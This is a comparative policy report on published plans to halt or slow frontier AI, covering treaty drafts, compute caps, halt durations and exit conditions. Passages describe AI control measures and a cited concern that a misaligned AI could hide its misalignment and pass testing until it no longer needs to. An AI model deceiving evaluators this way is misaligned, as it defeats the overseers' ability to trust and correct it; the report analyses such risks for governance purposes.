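# Published plans for halting or slowing frontier AI, compared

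## The plans, their authors and the ideas they share

The plans in this report would halt or slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time and the work of building their successors. A halt stops work on more capable general AI for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met, while a slowdown lets it continue at a deliberately limited pace. Most of the authors want to prevent or postpone superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

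Calls to halt or slow frontier AI became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) that Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other researchers and executives signed it. Critics replied that a stop would hamper innovation and give an advantage to whoever continued. An open letter can omit details such as who would enforce the stop and what would end it, and later writers have tried to supply them. No government has adopted any of their plans. The science magazine Nautilus reported in October 2026 that the United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

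### The worry, and those who reject it

Most of the authors mainly fear that people will lose control of the AI systems they build. An automated process, not an engineer, sets the billions or trillions of numbers inside a modern AI system, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will act in a situation unlike its training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what humans intend, before someone builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly cause its extinction. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues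 that many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because a handful of companies might absorb most economic activity and rival powers might go to war over the technology.

Speed makes this harder to manage. Once AI systems can do AI research, each advance might speed up the next, which writers in the field call an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues expect that this could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They cite forecasters whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

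Competition is also a problem, because even a company or state that takes the danger seriously gains little by stopping alone if it expects its rivals to continue. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by the *Los Angeles Times* that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." Nearly all the plans therefore end in an agreement between states, whatever they ask of governments in the meantime.

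How many experts share the fear depends on the probability used as a cutoff. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. That is a large minority for a risk this serious, though most respondents put the chance below 10%. Scher and colleagues add that someone unconcerned about misalignment might still want a halt, since it would also delay mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability.

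Others reject the premise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, gathered responses to the most recent scenario in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, including one from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the scenario so implausible that he was not sure where to start. Lee sees a wide divide between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, himself included, who do not. Joshua Saxe pointed to radiologists, whom AI was once expected to replace but did not. Mowshowitz accepts the premise, but he thinks that anyone who rejects it should oppose plans of this kind and say so plainly. That seems right, because such plans have serious drawbacks and little would justify them without a real prospect of superintelligence.

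### Training, inference and why hardware is the target

Training makes a model. As Aguirre describes it, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, so that the model scores better on some task. Post-training is further training that refines a model after its main training run. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a MIRI paper, treats the capacity to restrict each of the three separately, because each restriction suits a different situation. If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on new training does little about it, and authorities would have to control inference.

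The usual measure of training is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the two are easy to confuse. Roughly,

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s that each achieves × seconds of training.

Because chips differ in computing power, the drafters count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they would need about two years of uninterrupted work to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which the MIRI draft forbids training outright. A legal limit like this on the training compute of any one model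 is called a compute cap.

The number of operations stands in for a model's capabilities, which are what people worry about. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that more training compute tends to bring more capability, an observed regularity known as scaling laws, and that more capability can bring more risk. They also repeat a phrase from earlier work on compute governance, that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply them, and inspectors can count them. None of this is true of an algorithm, which anyone can copy. MIRI gives much the same reason for targeting hardware, which is that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

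The chips also have a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the high-end memory that AI chips need, as the campaign group PauseAI notes in *Building the Pause Button*. China has tried to build the whole chain at home. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote one of the plans, told Nautilus that China has probably come closer than anyone but is still not near. Because the supply chain is so narrow, MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* calls it simple to stop the production of new AI chips.

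Clark and Favaro doubt that hardware is so easy to police, writing that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the inputs to training have many other uses. Fithian answers such doubts by pointing to scale. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, too many to divert quietly while pretending to use them for something else. Both claims can be true, since a run of Astra's size could be easier to hide than a silo and still be hard to hide. But the scale argument weakens with algorithmic progress, as better methods reach the same capability with less training compute. Scholefield and colleagues also point out that the relation between compute and capability is an empirical pattern that could change. A plan that controls only chips would therefore work for a limited time, so several of the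 plans also restrict research.

### The documents

PauseAI's campaign demand (2024) is the closest successor to the 2023 open letter. It calls for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The version dated 9 October 2024 calls on a summit of national leaders to produce a treaty, to be signed by every UN member state, and to set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. PauseAI writes for governments and for the public whose support it seeks. It says individual countries, above all the US, can and should act before any treaty exists.

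Andrea Miotti had already drafted treaty language. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers heads of government a fourteen-article template that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its main provision bans AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the same article bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name. Scholefield and colleagues credit Akash Wasil as co-author.

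Miotti went on to write *A Narrow Path* with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. ControlAI, a campaign organisation, published it in October 2024 as a report for policymakers. *A Narrow Path* assumes that AI carries a risk of extinction and asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years. It proposes three phases, in which countries would first pass laws that keep anyone from building superintelligence, then build international institutions that keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry, and finally work on a science of AI that humans can control.

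Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published on 5 March 2025, is a long essay for general readers. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to "close the gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He does not object to systems with only one or two of these properties. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning capable systems that stay under human control. His proposed measures include caps on the computation used to train and run models, and strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

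Also in March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues published a review of earlier treaty proposals that ends with their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. The treaty is conditional because development above a compute threshold could continue under strict oversight unless a network of national AI safety institutes, which would have authority to pause it, found the risks unacceptable. Of all the plans, this one is closest to ordinary regulation, and its likely readers are officials and researchers already working on international AI governance.

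The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a forecast told as a story, with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and was meant for a wide public. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit.

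MIRI has produced two treaty texts. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It was a preliminary answer to members of both houses of Congress and others who had asked MIRI what legislation would help. Its drafters stressed that they were not policy experts and called it "a starting point, not an ending point". In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published the much fuller agreement cited above, a report with fifteen draft articles in its appendix. They propose a coalition led by the US and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence until development can go ahead safely, while leaving existing AI applications in use. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, so they write for governance researchers and for officials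 who may one day need a text at short notice.

The AI Futures Project published its second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, on 9 July 2026. In the story, the US and China agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence to 2040. Without it, according to the project's announcement, superintelligence would have come in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the view behind the slowdown, that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. Aguirre, by contrast, calls superhuman AI far from inevitable. The scenario's writers hoped to reach policymakers in Washington, among others, but a commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that much of it was too "out there" to persuade them.

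The newest plan is the "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed in a working paper in early October 2026. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, presented the plan to general readers in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026), published in the newspaper Mint. They argue that a global pause is feasible and could last a decade or more, and they leave policymakers to decide whether to have one.

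### What a demand, a treaty text and a scenario can show

These documents serve different purposes, so judging them all by one standard would be a mistake. PauseAI's demand sets a goal and lists ways to reach it. It names nine ways to check on training runs, from whistleblowers to energy monitoring, but doesn't work out how any of them would operate. That is enough detail for a campaign, but it gives critics little to test.

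A plan written as a treaty gives critics much more to examine, because they can find its gaps by reading the articles. Miotti's draft requires states to report where their large concentrations of chips are, but it only commits them to negotiate a protocol on independent inspection, and it also leaves the enforcement agency to later talks. The MIRI agreement fills these gaps with a governing council and a technical body, though a lawyer could find fault with their powers too. No draft can show that states would sign it or keep to it under pressure.

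A scenario follows one course of events year by year, so it has to deal with reactions, delays and cheating that a treaty text can pass over. Lawfare, the national security law publication, describes the method behind *AI 2040* as "scenario scrutiny": the authors test a policy by spelling out how it might work in practice. But they also choose what happens, as Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to *AI 2040*, acknowledges in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The authors stipulate that America makes only good decisions, but they have every other country behave as they think it really would, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves its interests. China's consent in the story is therefore a judgement that the authors argue for and readers can dispute.

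Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique a draft of the scenario, complained that it is hard to tell what the authors recommend from what they include for realism. Larsen replied that a supplement sorts the aspirational parts from the realistic ones, but Ngo's complaint still applies to anyone who reads only the story. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Greenblatt, one of its authors, says Plan A is not likely to happen. A vivid account of China keeping the deal is therefore evidence that the plan is coherent under its authors' assumptions, but very weak evidence that China would keep the deal.

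*AI 2027* does not offer its slowdown ending as a recommendation. Mowshowitz reads the ending as a desperate last attempt, a hard reset at the crucial moment that happens to work and so proves that survival was possible in theory. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the scenario's outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and few people would aim for either. Any useful detail in the slowdown ending about how a pause might unfold is part of a forecast.

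### The five options in *AI 2040*

In the story, the US presidential election of 2028 turns on AI, and in 2029 the new administration has to settle on a course. The authors describe five, which Mowshowitz summarises along these lines:

- Plan A, Coordinated Slowdown: make a verified deal with China to slow development.
- Plan B, Fight China: sabotage rival projects to buy time.
- Plan C, Burn the Lead: use up the American head start on caution, roughly the *AI 2027* scenario with somewhat more awareness of the danger.
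- Plan D, Race to superintelligence: carry on along the path the world is mostly still on.
- Plan S, Shut It All Down: stop frontier development completely.

The authors are sympathetic to Plan S but recommend Plan A because they expect a shutdown to be unstable and hard to win support for. Soares, MIRI's president, leans toward Plan S. He doubts that Plan A would work as written and thinks its best hope is that it might reveal warning signs, which could persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

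| Plan | Author | Date | Type | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap treaty | Miotti | November 2023 | Treaty text | Ban AI systems above a set amount of training compute |
| PauseAI Proposal | PauseAI | October 2024 (version) | Campaign demand | Pause training beyond GPT-4 until it is safe and under democratic control |
| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport (ControlAI) | October 2024 | Policy report | Prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years and build stable institutions |
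| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | March 2025 | Essay | Close off autonomous, general, superhuman AI and build tools instead |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield and colleagues | March 2025 | Review with treaty proposal | Oversee large-scale development and pause it if risks are unacceptable |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues (AI Futures Project) | April 2025 | Scenario (forecast) | Show one way events might turn out; no recommendation |
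| Draft treaty with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | MIRI | 2025 | Treaty text (preliminary) | Give lawmakers a concrete starting point |
| International agreement on superintelligence | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | Report with treaty text | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Larsen and colleagues (AI Futures Project) | July 2026 | Scenario (recommendation) | Delay superintelligence to 2040 through a US–China deal |
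| Hardwired pause | Fithian, Holliday, Eichengreen and colleagues | October 2026 | Working paper | Pause frontier training by replacing training-capable chips |

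## How long the halt lasts and what ends it

How long a halt should last depends on its purpose. Preparing for a disruptive technology might take a year or two. Solving alignment could take much longer, and nobody can set an end date in advance because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed one of the shortest halts. He would cut computing power for AI by 90–99% for one to two years to give people time to prepare, according to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on a last-minute stop that developers adopt on their own to solve alignment. In an earlier interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called that a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

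*A Narrow Path* asks for at least 20 years without superintelligence, during which other AI development would continue. Miotti defended the figure on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called it a "forcing function" because having a number lets the drafters ask whether their measures together would really hold superintelligence back that long. He also thinks governments need the time, because they would have to pass safety laws, set up international institutions and lay the foundations of a new science, and such projects tend to overrun. He allowed that the work might take less than 20 years, but said that people who know how slowly institutions form tend to think 20 is too few. The figure is therefore a planning target and gives little indication of when researchers will solve alignment.

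Scher and colleagues set no end date, since their halt lasts until developers can build superintelligence safely. PauseAI doesn't set one either, and if alignment proves unsolvable, which it accepts is possible, it wants nobody ever to train such systems. Fithian and his co-authors think a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, and presumably policymakers would decide when to end it.

Supporters of Plan S, the full shutdown, disagree about how long it should last. *AI 2040*, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, prefers a version that stops frontier development, gives the world several years to plan a safe way forward and then resumes. Others want a much longer shutdown. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant who had worked on the scenario favoured either a shutdown of more than 25 years or heavy restrictions on chip supply, which might gain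 15 to 30 years.

### Plan A from 2029 to 2040

Plan A has the most detailed timetable. After the US–China deal of 2029, the whole world stops new training runs while governments declare their computing infrastructure and negotiate. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, data centres would probably be limited to inference during this stage, in a way that other parties could verify.

Training resumes in the early 2030s. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, today's companies, from Anthropic to Alibaba, train their models in monitored data centres under a capability ceiling, a limit on how capable a model may be. The US and China raise the ceiling simultaneously and at the same rate, and people everywhere get access to the models. This is a slowdown only compared with an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox put economic growth in the scenario at about 85% by 2032–33.

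In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the limit on AI capability, at roughly the level of the best human experts. Companies run enormous numbers of these AIs without trusting them. Safety depends mainly on what researchers call control, which means keeping AIs where they could do no serious harm even if they tried. Alexander describes data centres with so little outgoing bandwidth that stealing a model over the network would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to humans. The scenario's governments stop at this level because nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence.

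The AIs then do most of the alignment research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out the steps:

1. Developers build the control systems, and adversarial teams keep attacking them to find weaknesses.
2. Developers use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every possible situation.
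3. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, potentially thinking much faster than people.
4. With their help, researchers develop systems that people can understand more reliably or even prove safe.

Alexander allows about ten years for this work, though a pause that starts in the mid-2030s leaves only about five before 2040. Kokotajlo finds a few years plausible if a billion aligned AIs work at a hundred times human speed. They would do 100 billion person-years of work each calendar year. That figure overstates the gain because many research steps have to wait for earlier ones, and work done in sequence would advance by only 100 years in the same time.

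Around 2040 in the Plan A story, governments give aligned AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which is the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. The AIs can then refuse to take part in a coup or an unprovoked launch, while human leaders continue to make policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander says it comes so quickly only to keep the narrative moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs ask for that long to be sure of their work. Superintelligence could therefore come much later than the handover.

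### What would have to be shown

| Plan | Length | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin's soft pause | One to two years | The date |
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | Stable international institutions, then a science that makes AI predictable and controllable |
| PauseAI Proposal | No date, possibly permanent | An international agency approves training once safety is certain and democratic control is in place |
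| MIRI agreement | No date | Developers can build superintelligence safely |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | As long as the risks are unacceptable | Presumably, the safety institutes find the risks acceptable |
| Hardwired pause | A decade or more | Presumably, a decision by policymakers |
| Plan A | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment is unsolved | Near-certainty that the AIs are fully aligned |
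| Plan S | Several years to several decades | A plan for a safe and broadly beneficial way forward |

Most of these conditions are goals that an official would struggle to apply as tests. MIRI's condition does not specify what evidence of safety would be enough. PauseAI is clearer about who must be convinced, because its proposed agency would approve each large training run. But it demands that safety "can be guaranteed" without defining a guarantee, and it warns against relying fully on model evaluations, which are the evidence a developer could most easily produce. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a co-author of *AI 2040* acknowledged that the scenario's version of Plan S trails off and ends ambiguously.

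Miotti comes closer to a usable test for lifting the halt. He told the Future of Life Institute that scaling laws do not let companies predict the point at which a system will write code as well as a given human or start to persuade people. He wants a science that makes such predictions before anyone builds the system, much as the thermometer turned hot and cold into quantities. Outsiders could check its forecasts against the systems that developers then built. This would still be only half of a test, because an accurate forecast of a system's capabilities does not establish how it will behave.

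Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that, under Plan A, "we" must be very certain the AIs are fully aligned before handing over to them. In his best case, researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove it aligned, or at least corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. Anyone competent, including a rival government, could check a proof. Without one, the US government might be convinced while the Chinese government was not, and "we" does not specify whose judgement would prevail.

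Any exit test short of proof faces a difficulty that Kokotajlo raised in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. A capable AI that understands its situation might realise that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to. Such an AI would behave well under testing, just as an aligned one would. Kokotajlo uses the point to explain why alignment will take more than a few months, but it also means that a halt could end because of excellent-looking but misleading evidence.

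### Why not simply wait

Alexander gives four reasons on Astral Codex Ten against a very long halt, though the difficulty of verifying alignment is an argument for one. He thinks the biggest risk is that the agreement collapses. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear arms for a few decades, but New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. By his count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *AI 2040* argues that if the race is going to restart anyway, it should restart early and under good conditions. It says even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade.

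These precedents give only weak support to a limit of ten years. START I entered into force in 1994, according to Just Security's *Arms Control After New START*, and its successor lapsed on 5 February 2026, according to Ibrahim's *From Treaty to Uncertainty* (2026). An AI agreement that lasted as long as the two treaties together would outlast the 20 years of *A Narrow Path* and run nearly three times as long as the period from 2029 to 2040. Restraint can also continue without a binding treaty. The US and the Soviet Union never brought the 1979 SALT II agreement into force, yet according to Just Security, both largely observed its limits until 1986.

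The Iranian case is more worrying, though interpretations of it differ. *AI breakout time* (2026), a short plan modelled on the Iran deal, attributes the collapse to geopolitical and domestic pressures that had little to do with the deal's design. It adds that China would be a far easier partner than Iran. Even if the design was not at fault, an AI agreement would face domestic pressures too, and several American presidents in a row would have to uphold it. Ibrahim describes arms control treaties as products of the threats and technologies of their time. If so, an AI treaty may become outdated sooner than a nuclear one.

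An AI deal may also be sturdier than a nuclear one. Kokotajlo pointed out to Rodriguez and Cox that a nuclear arsenal poses little danger to the country that owns it, whereas a government might well lose control of its own AI. Each side would therefore have a selfish reason to hold back. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion doubted this, arguing that if both governments fear AI, they will agree on a lower ceiling, but each will still gain from going slightly above it. Fear would then make the rules stricter without making anyone more likely to keep them. That seems right for small breaches but is less persuasive for a dash to superintelligence, where the country that cheats might be the first victim.

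Alexander's second reason is the risk of a covert project. He reports the scenario authors' calculation that a country training AI on a small hidden stock of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A deal that achieves its purpose within that time finishes before the covert project succeeds, but if the deal lasts longer, the parties have to find the project.

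The third reason is technical progress, which may eventually let developers use a university's equipment to train models that need a city-sized data centre today. PauseAI also foresees training that costs a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the concentration of chip manufacturing might stop giving governments leverage in about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or about 2036 on an optimistic one. Governments would lose this leverage as new factories open in countries under export restrictions and developers learn to spread training across many sites. MIRI thinks even advanced countries would likely need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain, which fits the later date better.

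If the pessimistic date is right, a deal struck in 2029 would have about three years before this advantage faded. Losing it would weaken Plan A much less than an agreement without China, because China is a party to Plan A and inspectors would also visit Chinese chip factories.

Alexander's last reason is that a delay also postpones whatever good AI could do. He says the main text of *AI 2040* leaves this out. The world would spend longer exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decay without AI's help. At some point the shrinking risk from AI falls below the growing risk from everything else. He thinks this reason alone would allow a delay of decades, but not centuries.

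### The case for a longer halt

Plan A fits into about a decade because AIs do most of the research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that ten years would probably not be enough if humans did it alone. The timetable therefore depends on whether people can trust expert-level AIs' output on alignment.

In a statement quoted by thezvi, Soares predicts that humans working on alignment with AIs will probably converge on wrong answers. He suspects that the honest answer is to back off from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would ignore it and continue. If the researchers were confidently mistaken, they would end the halt themselves, so more time at the mid-2030s level would not help much.

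He hopes that warning signs might prompt a switch to Plan S in an especially competent and lucky world. Plan A leaves room for something similar, since the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but by then the world would be in a more dangerous position. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the authors' default trajectory, in which only two months separate AI at the level of top experts from superintelligence. *AI breakout time* calls for at least two to three years between the permitted level and gravely dangerous AI, so that even a bad estimate would leave a year to react. Its author would destroy the weights of some existing models to get that margin. A covert project with few chips would need much longer than two months to reach superintelligence, but a government that openly left Plan A with its data centres intact might not, so Plan A also needs a way to destroy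 those data centres if the deal fails.

A long halt needs an account of what people would do with the extra decades. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion suggests enhancing human intelligence. The commenter thinks people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and that more intelligent people would be more likely to solve it or to find good reasons to keep waiting. The commenter imagines raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, which would make the average person as intelligent as roughly the top one in 740 people today.

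A scenario author replied that such a change would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely fast, because the first enhanced children would have to grow up before most parents chose the same for theirs. The author also doubted that enhancement would make the world safer, because many people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent. The commenter expected most enhanced people to want to stop anyone who raced. Another participant, posting as kman, had once written optimistically about gene editing in adults but now considers it out of reach without big breakthroughs. kman thinks editing future children is quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

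On those estimates, enhancement cannot be the purpose of a 20-year halt. Even a small group of enhanced researchers would need the two decades kman estimates, and then perhaps 25 years to grow up and train. An agreement that long would last more than ten years longer than the START treaties. The scenario author thought a few decades could help in other ways, for instance through better public reasoning or reliable lie detectors that would make agreements easier to check.

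Another commenter disputed the assumption that the world must return to a race if a deal collapses. If the parties dismantled the chip supply chain at the start, including the factories and their equipment, it might take 10 to 20 years after the deal failed to rebuild it and train cutting-edge AI again. Governments could use that time to revive the deal. The commenter also expects the world to become more peaceful and democratic over a century, so that a later attempt would go better. A scenario author thought the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner far more power if all other chips had been destroyed. The commenter replied that most chips probably fail after about five years of use, and a covert project would have nowhere to buy replacements.

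### What the choice turns on

*AI 2040*, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, says the choice between Plan A and Plan S might depend on two judgements: how stable the deal would be, and whether building more capable AIs early in it would add more danger than help. The case for Plan A over Plan S is stronger the less stable the deal looks and the safer and more useful those AIs look.

The second judgement matters more. If a deal could hold for 30 years, Plan A's supporters could still use expert-level AIs if those were trustworthy, and they would have two extra decades to check the results. If the deal lasts only ten years, human researchers would probably run out of time without AI help, but the shorter deadline wouldn't make that help any more reliable. If Soares is right about that help, a short deal fails under either plan, unless dismantling the supply chain keeps the race from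 restarting when the deal ends.

How long a deal lasts also depends partly on which plan the parties choose. Under Plan A, countries receive new technology and a share of the wealth for staying in the deal, while under a shutdown they have to keep giving something up. Plan A should therefore last longer, at least until one side decides that the AIs it already has are good enough to win with. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even if governments carried out Plan A, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. He prefers it because he thinks every alternative is worse, but his comparison with Plan S depends on the guess that a shutdown would collapse within a decade or so.

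## What training is forbidden

A halt of any length needs a rule that separates forbidden training from permitted training. Some plans cap the compute used in training. Others ban systems with certain capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train them, or require an agency's approval before each large run. Most plans combine these rules but rely mainly on one.

### The caps and why they differ

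Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval, and the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and estimate the total computation. The authorities could pause such a run if the model showed worrying capabilities. Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

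The earlier treaty draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), also prohibits systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it starts regulating them at 10²¹, a tenth of the MIRI figure. Developers of systems between those two thresholds would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities.

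Scher and colleagues set a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. Their cap is somewhat below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The margin also allows for algorithmic progress. A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute than a phrase such as "dangerous system". As a precedent, they cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the US and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

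Aguirre puts his cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's and more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote in March 2025. Developers would have to report their totals from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards. He wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he concedes that a cap is unlikely to prevent disruptive human-level AI unless it is quite low. Below the cap, he relies on licences and on strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault. His plan therefore depends mostly on these other rules, with the cap as a backstop, whereas MIRI's cap would stop progress.

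The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would let national AI safety institutes set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Crossing it would trigger audits but no automatic ban. Existing laws use thresholds in a similar way. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required reports above 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues note that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than these laws. One proposal, by Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

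| Plan | Oversight begins | Ban begins |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP (joint laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| PauseAI | About 1 billion parameters (given as an example) | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's, unless safety is guaranteed |
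| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP (reporting) | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The safety institutes decide | No fixed point |

Even the lowest caps would allow many useful systems. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, AlphaFold used about 2 × 10²⁰, below the level where Miotti's regulation starts. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for larger specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars or medicine, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

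### How long a forbidden run takes

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that they achieve 40% of that speed. A thousand of them then perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,

and they reach the MIRI cap after

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same sum gives the times for other limits and other numbers of chips:

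| Training compute | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 10 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years | 79 years | 10 months |

Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. They estimate that a cluster of sixteen would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, rather than the five in the table, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast on an H100. On either estimate, a small group could pass the 10²² limit within weeks without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed innocuous, and they consider a secret run to 10²⁴ "somewhat impractical". The limit on further training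 of existing models is easier to break, because the same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in two and a half to six months.

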